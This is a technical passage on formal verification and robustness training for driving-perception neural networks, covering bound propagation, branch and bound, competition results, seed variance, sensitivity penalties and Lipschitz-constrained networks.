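The simplest form of bound propagation uses intervals. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.6 and 1.4, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.6, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 0.6. Subtracting the largest value of the second term from the smallest value of the first gives y ≥ 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.

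No input produces y = 0, because the sum equals 0.6 only when x₁ is 0.4 and the difference equals 0.6 only when x₁ is 0.8. Interval arithmetic does not account for both units reading the same x₁, so it gives a range of 0 to 1.4, which is 1.75 times as wide as the true range of 0.4 to 1.2. If ten successive layers each widened the range by that factor, the final range would be about 270 times as wide as the true one.

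CROWN, a method from 2018, avoids much of this error by keeping the inputs as symbols. Where the sum entering a ReLU has the same sign over the whole input set, the ReLU is exactly linear and needs no approximation. Where the sum z can take either sign, the unit is undecided, and CROWN encloses the bent ReLU curve between two straight lines. If z lies between l and u, the lines are, as Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*,

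αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

In the example, only x₁ − x₂ is undecided, with l = −0.2 and u = 0.6, so the upper line is 0.75z + 0.15. Because y subtracts this ReLU, the upper line gives a lower bound on y:

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.75(x₁ − x₂) − 0.15 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.15.

Both coefficients are positive, so the right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.2, where it equals 0.3. This bound is much better than 0 but still doesn't prove y ≥ 0.35. For a deeper network, CROWN substitutes such lines layer by layer from the output back to the input, until it has one linear expression in the pixel values.

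The upper bound on y depends on the free slope α. With α = 0 the bound is 1.4, and with α = 1 it is 2x₂, which is at most 1.2, the true maximum of y. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for the best slopes, but it can't improve the lower bound of 0.3, because that bound depends on the upper line, which has no free slope.

The proof treats the two signs of x₁ − x₂ separately. If the difference is zero or positive, the second ReLU passes it unchanged and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.4. If the difference is negative, the second ReLU outputs zero and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.6. The true minimum is therefore 0.4, so the network meets the requirement.

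The undecided unit causes all of the looseness in the linear bound. At x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.2, its true output is 0.2, but the upper line gives 0.3. This excess of 0.1 equals the gap between the linear bound and the true minimum. If the range of x₁ started at 0.6 instead of 0.4, x₁ − x₂ could never be negative, and the linear bound would be exact without splitting. Smaller input sets generally leave fewer units undecided, and some training penalties also aim to reduce their number.

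### Branch and bound, and the worst case

Branch and bound repeats this split as often as necessary. The verifier first calculates a linear bound for the whole input set. If the bound is too loose, it picks an undecided unit and creates two subproblems, one for each sign. It then drops every subproblem whose new bound meets the requirement and splits the others again. Most tools also search for counterexamples, since finding one ends the work. In the worst case, the verifier fixes the sign of every undecided unit. The network is then linear on each remaining piece, so the verifier can compute an exact answer.

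A verifier could divide the input ranges instead. In the example, cutting x₁ at 0.6 settles the upper half, but the linear bound for the lower half is only 0.33, so that half needs another cut. With hundreds of thousands of pixel values, halving ranges quickly becomes impractical, and splitting on units usually works better.

The choice of unit also affects the running time. Björklund and colleagues compared ten rules for choosing a unit in the related task of mapping which inputs lead to a given output. Rules based on how far the straight lines depart from the ReLU tended to make faster progress than a rule that divides sample inputs evenly.

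The signs of k undecided units can have up to 2ᵏ combinations, or about a billion for 30 units. No known method avoids this kind of growth in every case, because deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Problems in the class NP have solutions that are quick to check, and here a proposed counterexample can be checked by running the network. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for any of them would give fast methods for all the others.

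The proof of hardness turns 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and solving it means deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. If true is 1 and false is 0, the unit ReLU(b − a − c) equals 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. For inputs between 0 and 1, ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1, so a second output can rule out fractions. The network has an input with no failed clauses and no fractions exactly when the formula has a solution. A complete verifier that was always fast would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

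This result concerns the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a benchmark whose designer encoded 100 formulas, each with up to 100 variables, as ReLU networks. Four tools solved all 100.

### Haze, contrast and blur

A network can be easier to verify against a physical disturbance than against a tiny norm ball, even though the disturbance changes the image far more. In the uniform haze model described earlier, increasing the haze level ε moves the image along a straight line from the clear picture to a uniform image in the haze colour. The verifier has to check only the images on this line, whereas a norm ball around a 32 by 32 pixel colour image extends in 3,072 directions.

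Suppose the small network's inputs move in a straight line from (0.4, 0.6) to (0.8, 0.2). Their sum stays at 1, and their difference changes sign once, a quarter of the way along. Up to that point y is 1, then it falls steadily to 0.4. Checking the ends of these two straight pieces gives the exact minimum. A real network has more pieces, but a line usually crosses far fewer of them than a ball contains.

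Paterson and colleagues used this property in DeepCert. They extended Marabou so that every pixel is a linear function of ε, limited ε to between 0 and p, and checked whether any wrong class could score at least as high as the right one. Repeating the check for different values of p locates the haze level at which the classifier first fails.

Six classifiers were trained to tell apart seven German speed-limit signs in images of 32 by 32 pixels. The proofs cover only the two smallest networks, which classified 82% and 85% of clean signs correctly, and only the effect of haze on 30 images of the 70 km/h sign. The two convolutional networks, with accuracies of 98.8% and 98.4%, were only tested. For all 30 images, the proof and the tests gave the same haze limit. The proofs added assurance about the haze levels between those tested but revealed no failure that the tests had missed.

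Contrast and blur were also tested but not proved. The contrast formula is

x′ = (x − 0.5ε) / (1 − ε), clipped to between 0 and 1,

which is not linear in ε. With t = 1/(1 − ε), however, it becomes 0.5 + (x − 0.5)t before clipping. That is linear in t, so in principle a verifier for ReLU networks could handle contrast exactly too. Blur is more awkward because its weights follow a bell curve whose shape changes with the width. A developer could divide the widths into short steps and add a margin for the curve within each one.

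In the tests, the best network depended on the disturbance. Of the two convolutional networks, the one that was more accurate on clean signs did worse than the other once ε passed about 0.7, and it also did worse under contrast changes. One of the larger ReLU-only networks tolerated haze fairly well but contrast changes poorly.

Haze had almost no effect on the classification of the 50 km/h sign because both convolutional networks also classified a blank, haze-coloured image as that sign. A proof that their answer for this sign holds under any amount of haze could be valid, yet the same networks would output a speed limit for an image showing only haze.

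The effect of fog depends on distance, so the pixel values in a road scene follow a curve as the fog thickens. The straight line between a clear image and a foggy one, such as those used in the CARLA steering study, only approximates the scene at intermediate fog densities.

Stickers and patches of sunlight require another kind of set, in which a few pixels can take any colour and the rest stay fixed. Björklund and colleagues studied patches of 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels on small images, including images of traffic signs. Their method finds a region of patch patterns that provably leave the answer correct and estimates what share of all patterns that region covers, rather than giving only a yes or no. Within a ten-minute limit, it finished about three times as many of the non-trivial cases as its predecessor. However, each analysis covers only one position of the patch, and a 6 by 6 patch has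 729 possible positions in an image of 32 by 32 pixels.

### Weather from a generative model

Some changes, such as a wet road under a dark sky, have no convenient formula, so Yuan and colleagues represent them with a generative model, a network trained to produce images. Their framework, GCERT, describes a change as a straight line in the space of numbers that control the generator. They train the generator so that moving along the line gradually alters the intended property and nothing else. If the generator consists of linear pieces, a complete verifier can analyse it and the perception network as one network.

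They carried out complete certification only on four small networks that recognise handwritten digits. On average over 100 images, the simplest network gave the same answer for rotations up to 41 degrees, and a deeper one up to 72 degrees. Training the deeper network on rotated, shifted and resized digits raised the limit to 90 degrees. Certifying each image took less than four seconds, which confirms that following a line can be fast even when the change is large.

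The driving experiment applied an incomplete verifier to a network that predicts the steering angle, using 500 dashcam images of 256 by 128 pixels. The table gives the share of images for which the verifier proved that the network keeps its steering decision.

| Strength of the weather filter, from 0 to 1 | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97.5% | 96.2% |
| 0.5 | 80.3% | 75.2% |
| 0.8 | 70.9% | 61.7% |

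At the greatest filter strength, 38% of the images have no certificate for fog. Some of those failures may be real changes in steering, and others may come from loose bounds, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. The filter strength has no physical unit, so an engineer can't translate 0.8 into a visibility in metres. A successful proof covers only the fog that this generator can produce, which excludes the glow of headlights in fog if the generator never learned to produce it.

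The 2026 verification competition included a similar test for distance. A generator network draws a vehicle at a requested distance ahead, using four other numbers to vary the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The estimate must stay close to the requested distance. Of 21 cases, the leading tool proved 8, found counterexamples for 12 and did not resolve one. This requirement is closer to what a braking system needs than a requirement that a class label stay fixed, but a counterexample could come from an error in either network, since the generator may have drawn the vehicle at the wrong distance.

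Real geometry can also define the input set, as in the MetaRoom benchmark, which calculates how the image of an indoor scene changes when the camera moves. The leading tool settled 99 of the benchmark's 100 cases, 93 of them with proofs. But the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, and a bump in the road would move a windscreen camera much further.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

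Researchers have compared verifiers in this competition every year since 2020. An instance is typically one image with one perturbation size. In 2026, 13 tools took part. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines the linear bounds described above with branch and bound on a graphics processor.

Branching seems to account for much of this success. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that used an attack and CROWN-style bounds without branching, produced only 544 proofs. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and the designers of several benchmarks had removed the cases that CROWN alone could prove.

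The table shows how α,β-CROWN performed on the benchmarks most relevant to perception.

| Network and input | Instances | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier, 138 million parameters, 150,528 input values | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Reduced YOLOv2 object detector, 52 × 52 pixels | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights, 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 pixels | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
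| Residual networks for 100 classes of everyday objects, 32 × 32 pixels | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers, 32 × 32 pixels | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Collins Aerospace network, about 1.2 million input values | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

VGG-16 was the largest perception network with proofs in this competition. The perturbations tested on it ranged from a single pixel to every pixel. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, since the vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 and 77 of their cases remained undecided. Difficulty depends more on how many units the perturbation leaves undecided and how complicated the network's functions are.

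The YOLO result is the most relevant to vehicles, but the network it covers is still far from a production detector. The designers replaced the main part of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network and trained it to resist attacks. SMIRK's camera produces about 133 times as many pixels as this network takes as input, and shrinking one of its frames to the network's 52 rows would leave the pedestrian at 80 metres about two pixels tall. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) uses the same benchmark, so the test detector didn't grow between the two years.

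The requirement in this benchmark is also modest. At least one of the detector's 845 candidate boxes must still predict the same object with enough confidence. A network could meet it while also reporting several objects that don't exist. The proof applies to the raw output, before the software merges overlapping boxes into a final list.

α,β-CROWN proved none of the statements about traffic signs, where the perturbations allowed each pixel to change by between 1 and 15, apparently in grey levels. The counterexamples show that most of these statements were false, although two of the three classifiers recognised more than 95% of German signs in ordinary tests. The Collins Aerospace network, whose input is larger than a colour image of 640 by 480 pixels, yielded six counterexamples and no proofs. A large network can still yield counterexamples because a single bad input is enough to disprove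 a statement.

Training a network for verification makes a proof more likely to succeed but reduces the network's accuracy. For changes of up to two grey levels, the best such network in the competition had a certified accuracy of 66% on images of 32 by 32 pixels and an accuracy of 84% on clean images. For changes of up to eight grey levels, the best certified accuracy was about 35%, and clean accuracy fell to 57%. Even with specially trained networks and up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 cases.

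The time limits are too long for verifying each frame while the car is driving. The YOLO benchmark allowed an average of five minutes per image, and a camera running at 30 frames a second would record 9,000 more frames in that time. The certificates can therefore cover only test images chosen beforehand, as with randomized smoothing.

### Mistakes in the proofs

Verifiers sometimes give wrong answers. Under the competition rules, a reported proof counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 images, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had already removed nearly every image for which an attack could find a counterexample, so the benchmark would probably not expose an unsound verifier. ACT's count may be right, but the competition results aren't enough to confirm it.

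Another benchmark contains counterexamples deliberately hidden where ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them. NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, received eight penalties on this benchmark for wrong or unsupported answers, and even α,β-CROWN received one. The organisers want verifiers to eventually output proofs that a separate program can check. An assessor would then need to trust only the checking program, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

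Until then, a developer can run two independently written verifiers, and writing one has become much easier. The runner-up, Vibecheck, took two months to build with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and settled 3,108 instances in the main track without a penalty.

Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds at every step, so a proven bound may not hold exactly on the vehicle. The competition accepts a counterexample that misses the output requirement by up to 0.0001 but doesn't count it as refuting another tool's proof. A developer can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter requirement than the vehicle needs, with a margin based on measurements of the final hardware.

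### When the network is retrained

A proof applies to one set of weights. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much a network's provable robustness changes when a developer retrains it and changes only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training.

Le and Cao trained ten small residual networks to classify handwritten digits and ten to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. They stopped training once accuracy reached 99.4% on the digits or 84% on the Mars images, so the networks in each group were almost equally accurate. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for every network in a group, with a limit of five minutes per image, and counted how many images it could certify at several sizes of ℓ∞ perturbation.

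| Images | Perturbation size | Mean share certified | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The standard deviation in accuracy was only 0.057 points for the digits and 0.198 for Mars. Two networks for the digits can therefore have nearly identical test accuracy but differ by tens of points in the share of images certified.

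These figures exaggerate the differences between the networks. Between perturbation sizes of 0.006 and 0.008, the mean share for digits falls by about 30 points for each increase of 0.001, so a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.001, or 14%, in the perturbation a network can tolerate. Where the curve is this steep, a small difference in tolerance moves many images over the limit at once. The spread in shares still matters to a developer with a fixed limit, because the requirement applies at that limit.

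Le and Cao also compared their results with 11 papers on certified robustness, whose largest reported improvements ranged from about 2 to 10 points. None of the papers gave confidence intervals. The variation between digit networks was clearly larger than any of these improvements, so luck may explain much of some published gains. But Le and Cao used ordinary training. Researchers in this field often train networks specifically to be certifiable, and the variation between seeds could be smaller for those networks. The study also used only ten seeds per group, one network design and no driving images.

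If a carmaker retrains its detector after approval, checking that accuracy has stayed the same won't reveal a loss of provable robustness. In the digit experiment, a network one standard deviation below the mean would have certificates for about 25% of the images instead of 54%. An audited process like the one the Netherlands has proposed would therefore have to require every release to be verified against the same threshold. Updating the existing weights with a little extra training might change the result less than starting from a new seed, but Le and Cao didn't test that.

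The maker could also train ten networks and release the one with the most certificates. Le and Cao call this unsound because it treats luck as an improvement in the method. It is more defensible as a way of choosing one network, since each certificate is valid for that network even if it did well by luck. But its advantage may not extend to other images. When Le and Cao split their test images into two halves, the correlation between the networks' scores on the halves was at least 0.966 for the digits but as low as 0.311 for Mars. The maker should therefore use one set of images to choose the network and another to report its certified share.

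## Training networks to be less sensitive, unit by unit

Testing and verification assess a network after training, but a developer can also train the network to react less to perturbations. A unit-level sensitivity penalty is a term in the training objective that penalizes strong reactions in individual units. A disturbance has to pass through the inner layers to reach the output, so units that hardly react should pass little of it on.

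### The penalty and one training step

Let h_i(x) be the activation of unit i for the image x, and let δ be a perturbation. The unit's sensitivity is

s_i = E[ |h_i(x + δ) − h_i(x)| ],

where E stands for the average over training images and perturbations. If the unit is a channel, the developer also averages over all positions in its grid. The training objective becomes

L = L_task + λ Σ w_i s_i.

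L_task is the ordinary training error, such as from missing or misplaced boxes. The weight w_i sets how much unit i counts toward the penalty, and λ sets how much the whole penalty counts relative to L_task.

The ReLU unit in the first section's example has a first weight of 2. Noise of 0.1 in its first input raised its activation by 0.2 on one image and left it unchanged on the other, so the unit's sensitivity over the two images is 0.1.

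In each training step, the computer runs a small batch of images and a perturbed copy of each through the network. It calculates the task error and the differences in the selected activations, works out how the total would change with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total. In the example, the change in activation is 0.1 times the first weight on one image and zero on the other, so the average change rises by 0.05 for each unit of weight. With λ = 5, w_i = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the penalty lowers the first weight by 0.1 × 5 × 0.05 = 0.025, from 2 to 1.975. The task error may push the same weight up, and over many steps the weight settles where the two effects balance.

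If λ is too large, training produces a network whose units barely respond to anything, including pedestrians. A ReLU network can also lower the penalty without becoming more robust. If training divides one layer's activations by ten and multiplies the next layer's weights by ten, the output stays the same, but the first layer's measured sensitivity falls tenfold. Dividing each change in activation by the activation's typical size prevents this.

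### Choosing units, layers and perturbations

The best-known version of the penalty comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*. Their perturbations are attacks, made by repeatedly following the slope of the network's error and changing each pixel by up to eight grey levels in total. They rank the units in each layer of an ordinary trained network by sensitivity and penalise only the top 10%. They combine the penalty with adversarial training, which trains the network to classify attacked images correctly.

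The table shows their results for a network with 13 convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes.

| Training method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.1% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial | 85.1% | 37.4% |
| Adversarial, penalty on a random 10% of units | 83.5% | 35.5% |
| Adversarial, penalty on all units | 85.2% | 37.9% |
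| Adversarial, penalty on the most sensitive 10% | 86.0% | 39.6% |

Adversarial training accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and the penalty adds 2.2 points. Penalising random units made the network worse, so the choice of units matters. On photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, the penalty raised accuracy under attack from 11.4% to 13.0%. The gains are small, and Le and Cao's experiments with random seeds suggest that a developer should repeat the training several times before relying on them.

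Zhang and colleagues got their best result by penalising layers 8 to 13 and keeping the earlier layers fixed. That choice may not suit sensor noise, because noise and attacks affected the layers of an ordinary network differently. The relative change in activations grew from layer to layer under attack, but under Gaussian noise it peaked at the third layer, dropped suddenly and then rose again. A developer concerned mainly with camera noise therefore has reason to penalise the early layers too, and to draw δ from a measured noise model instead of an attack.

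The most sensitive units also carry much of the information the network needs, which helps explain why making them less sensitive lowers accuracy on clean images. When Zhang and colleagues scaled the outputs of the most sensitive 10% of units in an ordinary network to about 0.7 of normal, its accuracy collapsed. Doing the same to an equal number of other units had little effect. A sensitivity penalty can suppress the response to a distant pedestrian along with the response to noise, because both can be small changes in the image. Only the developer's choice of perturbations and the task error, which opposes the penalty, limit this effect.

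### Penalties on the Jacobian

For very small perturbations, a developer can calculate sensitivity without drawing any samples. The Jacobian J is a matrix whose entry J_ci is the rate at which output c changes with input value i, so a small perturbation δ changes the outputs by about Jδ. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, work out the average effect of independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. When they square the change and take the average, the products of noise from different pixels cancel and each squared noise value contributes σ², which leaves

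E‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² ≈ σ²‖J‖²,

where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries.

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, add (λ/2)‖J‖² to the training objective. Calculating this term exactly takes one backward pass through the network for each output, or 1,000 passes for a classifier with 1,000 classes. They instead estimate it by picking a random direction among the outputs and calculating how fast the scores change along it, which takes one pass and gives the right answer on average. Training takes about 1.3 times as long as usual, and at most about twice as long in their experiments. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) also found that the random estimate did not reduce accuracy, and that penalising the raw scores worked somewhat better than penalising the probabilities calculated from them.

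On handwritten digits, Hoffman and colleagues' penalty reduced the size of the Jacobian from 32.9 to 1.1, so the same small noise should move the scores about 30 times less. Accuracy stayed at about 99%. Weight decay alone, a standard technique that penalises large weights, reduced the Jacobian to 4.6 without lowering accuracy. A fair test of a sensitivity penalty should therefore use a network trained with weight decay as the baseline.

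The Jacobian penalty is closely related to the unit-level one. For small Gaussian noise, a unit's average change is about 0.8σ times the length of its gradient, the list of rates at which its activation changes with each input value. But the gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to an image. Suppose the sum entering the example unit is −0.05. The ReLU's output and slope are both zero, so a Jacobian penalty measures no sensitivity. Raising the first input by 0.1 brings the sum to 0.15 and switches the unit on. A penalty that runs the perturbed image through the network measures this change.

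Novak and colleagues compared thousands of networks and found that those with smaller Jacobians tended to be more accurate on new images. They also found that networks were much more stable near their training data than away from it. A penalty calculated on clear daytime images may therefore have little effect on how the network behaves in fog.

*Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2018) penalises variation in the network's outputs over a whole norm ball around each training image. The method calculates a lower and an upper bound on every output and multiplies the widths of these ranges, which gives the volume of a box containing every possible output. This covers perturbations of a realistic size, but volume can be a misleading measure of sensitivity. A box measuring 0.01 by 10 has a tenth of the volume of one measuring 1 by 1, even though one of its outputs can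 vary ten times as much.

### A penalty that makes proofs easier

Because undecided ReLU units slow a verifier down, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, train networks to have fewer of them. In each training step, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the sum entering each unit. The penalty for that unit is

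−tanh(1 + u·l),

where tanh is a smooth curve that runs from −1 to 1. If both bounds have the same sign, u·l is positive and the penalty is close to its minimum. An undecided unit with bounds of −2 and 2 gets a penalty of almost 1. For the undecided unit in the previous section's hand-worked example, with bounds of −0.2 and 0.6, the penalty is −0.71, because a small shift would settle it. Interval arithmetic overestimates how many units are undecided but never overlooks one.

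On handwritten digits, a strong version of the penalty cut the number of undecided units by 84% and made proofs 65 times faster, while accuracy fell by one percentage point. Milder versions made proofs 4 to 13 times faster and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. Xiao and colleagues had already made verification easier with simpler measures, pushing small weights towards zero and removing the smallest. These raised the share of images the verifier proved robust, out of those it tried, from 19% with an hour for each to 89% with two minutes for each.

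The results on CIFAR-10, for changes of up to eight grey levels, show what the penalty does and doesn't improve.

| Measure | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 50.69% | 40.45% |
| Accuracy under a strong attack | 31.28% | 26.78% |
| Provable accuracy, two minutes per image | 7.09% | 20.27% |

Provable accuracy nearly tripled because the penalty made the network easier to analyse, which let the verifier finish more proofs in time. The penalty did not make the network more robust, and the network did worse under attack. Both provable figures are now out of date, since the best network of this type in the 2026 competition reached about 35%.

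### Cheng's loss for lane position

*Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving* (Cheng, 2019) applies a penalty to a driving task. The network estimates the horizontal position of the centre of the car's lane in a camera image. The developer first sets a tolerance Δ, and any estimate within Δ of the label counts as having no error. The tolerance is there because even the correct answer is uncertain. People often differed by 10 pixels when labelling the same 1,280-pixel-wide image twice.

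The developer then chooses an inner layer and a bound κ. For each training image, the computer lets each activation entering that layer vary by up to κ in either direction and propagates the resulting ranges to the output. The penalty depends on how far the output range extends beyond the tolerance. If the tolerance runs from −1 to 4 and the output range from −2 to 5.5, the range overshoots by 1 at the bottom and 1.5 at the top. The loss for that output is half the sum of these overshoots, or 1.25, which the training objective squares.

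Starting near the output keeps the ranges fairly narrow however deep the network is. Cheng also measures the output against the true label rather than the network's answer on the clean image, so a zero loss would prove that the estimate is both stable and correct to within Δ.

The guarantee covers any image whose activations at the chosen layer are within κ of those for a training image, if the loss for that training image is zero. Cheng notes that in practice the loss does not reach zero over the whole training set. The developer also has to find out which sensor disturbances stay within κ. Fog might change the activations by far more than κ, and no formula converts fog density into a distance at that layer. Cheng acknowledges that the method can't support claims about parts of the operational design domain far from the training data.

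Cheng trained 20 networks on motorway images from the TuSimple lane dataset and gave the best six another ten rounds of training with the new loss. Cheng then measured how strong a simple attack had to be to move an accurate estimate by 80 pixels. For some networks, most images now required a stronger attack, but for at least one the extra training made little difference. Because the comparison was with the same six networks before the extra rounds, some of the gain could have come from longer training. A control group given ten more rounds of ordinary training would have shown how much.

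### Hard limits on the whole network

All these penalties are soft, meaning they discourage large changes during training but don't rule them out. A hard limit restricts the network's design so that no input can produce a change above a known size. Much of the recent progress has come from this approach. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), networks with a limited Lipschitz constant and randomized smoothing now give the best certified results for perturbations measured by straight-line (ℓ2) distance.

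The output of a function with Lipschitz constant L never changes by more than L times the change in its input. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, L is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input. A ReLU has a constant of 1. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so if every layer has a constant of 1, the network's constant can't exceed 1.

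The tutorial by Brau and colleagues describes three ways to achieve this. The oldest is a penalty, ‖WᵀW − I‖², where W is a layer's weight matrix and I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when W is orthogonal, so that multiplying by W preserves the length of every input. Training usually gets the penalty only close to zero, and the small errors multiply across layers. If each of 32 layers has a Lipschitz constant of 1.05, the bound for the network is 1.05³², or about 4.8. The second method trains parameters without constraints and uses a formula that always turns them into an acceptable matrix, for example by dividing a matrix by its largest stretching factor. The third starts with orthogonal matrices and uses a training algorithm that keeps them orthogonal at every step.

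Once the developer knows L, a certificate takes one run of the network. If the highest score exceeds the second highest by a margin M, the answer can't change for any perturbation shorter than

R = M / (L√2).

The factor √2 arises because a perturbation can lower the first score and raise the second at the same time. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, states a version of this theorem for other measures of distance. With a margin of 0.5 and L = 1, the radius is about 0.35. A vehicle could calculate this radius for every live frame, whereas randomized smoothing and formal verification are too slow for that.

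A large margin does not certify robustness unless L is known. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary 56-layer network classified a CIFAR-10 image with a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of length 0.07 was enough to reduce that margin to zero. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image.

A hard limit on sensitivity doesn't produce large margins on its own, so the training objective has to encourage them. One common objective penalizes the network whenever the correct class's score leads by less than √2·L·ε, where ε is the intended radius. For ε = 0.42 and L = 1, the required lead is about 0.6.

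### Certified accuracy in 2026

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses the third method and reports some of the best results so far. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one stated. The radii in the table are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255.

| Images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
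|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

The networks in the first two rows were trained with extra images from a generative model. On the full ImageNet set, a network with two billion parameters reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14. A second network of the same size, trained for a radius of 1, reached 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. Training for the larger radius therefore lowered clean accuracy by 16 points. Randomized smoothing still certifies larger radii. Cohen and colleagues used it in 2019 to certify 19% of ImageNet images at a radius of 2.

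Larger networks and more data both improve certified accuracy. The earlier network that Hu and colleagues use for comparison on ImageNet certified 14.2% at a radius of 1. But Brau and colleagues report that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds only about five points, so each further gain requires far more images than the last.

These radii are small compared with ordinary sensor noise. Noise of two grey levels has a length of about 0.43 in a CIFAR-10 image, slightly more than the largest radius in the table. The same noise has a length of 7.5 in a colour image of 640 by 480 pixels, about 21 times the radius of 0.35 in the example above.

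Better training can't close this gap completely. An earlier section described a pedestrian in a dark coat at 80 metres in fog. The coat covers about 140 pixels and differs from the fog behind it by about 0.14 in brightness, so the images with and without the pedestrian are about 2.9 apart. A detector that answers correctly on both images can't have a certified radius above 1.45 on both, because some image would then fall within both radii and require two different answers. So no useful detector could be certified against every perturbation of length 7.5.

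The method also works only for some networks. Many current driving detectors include attention layers, the main component of transformers. These layers multiply parts of the input by one another and so have no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have designed substitutes, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks. Most published results are for classifying whole images, although researchers have begun to apply hard limits to segmentation.

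The certificates depend on a correct value of L. A popular method for calculating a matrix's largest stretching factor approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives too small an L and too large a radius. If the program returns 0.9 when the true value is 1, every radius is 11% too long. Brau and colleagues cite a demonstration in which faulty software certified a digit classifier on 98.42% of test images at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks within that radius succeeded on most of them. Bounding L from above avoids this error, but rounding can cause others. Hu and colleagues train with low-precision numbers to save time, so a developer should recalculate L from the final weights.

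### Training on noisy data

A simpler alternative is to add noise to the training images and keep the original labels. The network then has to give the right answer on noisy images, but its inner units can change freely as long as later layers cancel the effect. For a network that estimates a single quantity y, such as a distance, and behaves almost linearly over the range of the noise, the average squared error is

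E[(f(x + δ) − y)²] ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ²‖∇f(x)‖²,

where ∇f(x) is the network's gradient. Training on noise therefore acts like a Jacobian penalty with a weight of σ². For camera noise of two grey levels, this weight is only about 0.00006. An explicit penalty lets the developer set a higher weight without making the training images unrealistically noisy. For large changes such as fog the approximation fails, but training on degraded images is still possible.

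*Robust Fusion of Object-Level V2X for Learned 3D Object Detection* (Ostendorf, Reiher and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the strength of the training noise matters. The detector combines six cameras with radio messages in which other road users report their position, heading and speed. The researchers simulated these messages from the correct labels in nuScenes and then added errors to them, so the noise is in the messages rather than the camera pixels. The results show how a network learns to rely on one source of information.

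With cameras alone, the detector scored 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. A network trained on perfect messages scored 0.90 when the messages were perfect and 0.02 under the heaviest noise, so it had learned to rely on the messages and make little use of the cameras. Training with low noise gave 0.80 on perfect messages and 0.37 under heavy noise, slightly below the score with cameras alone. Training with high noise gave 0.64 on perfect messages and 0.53 under heavy noise.

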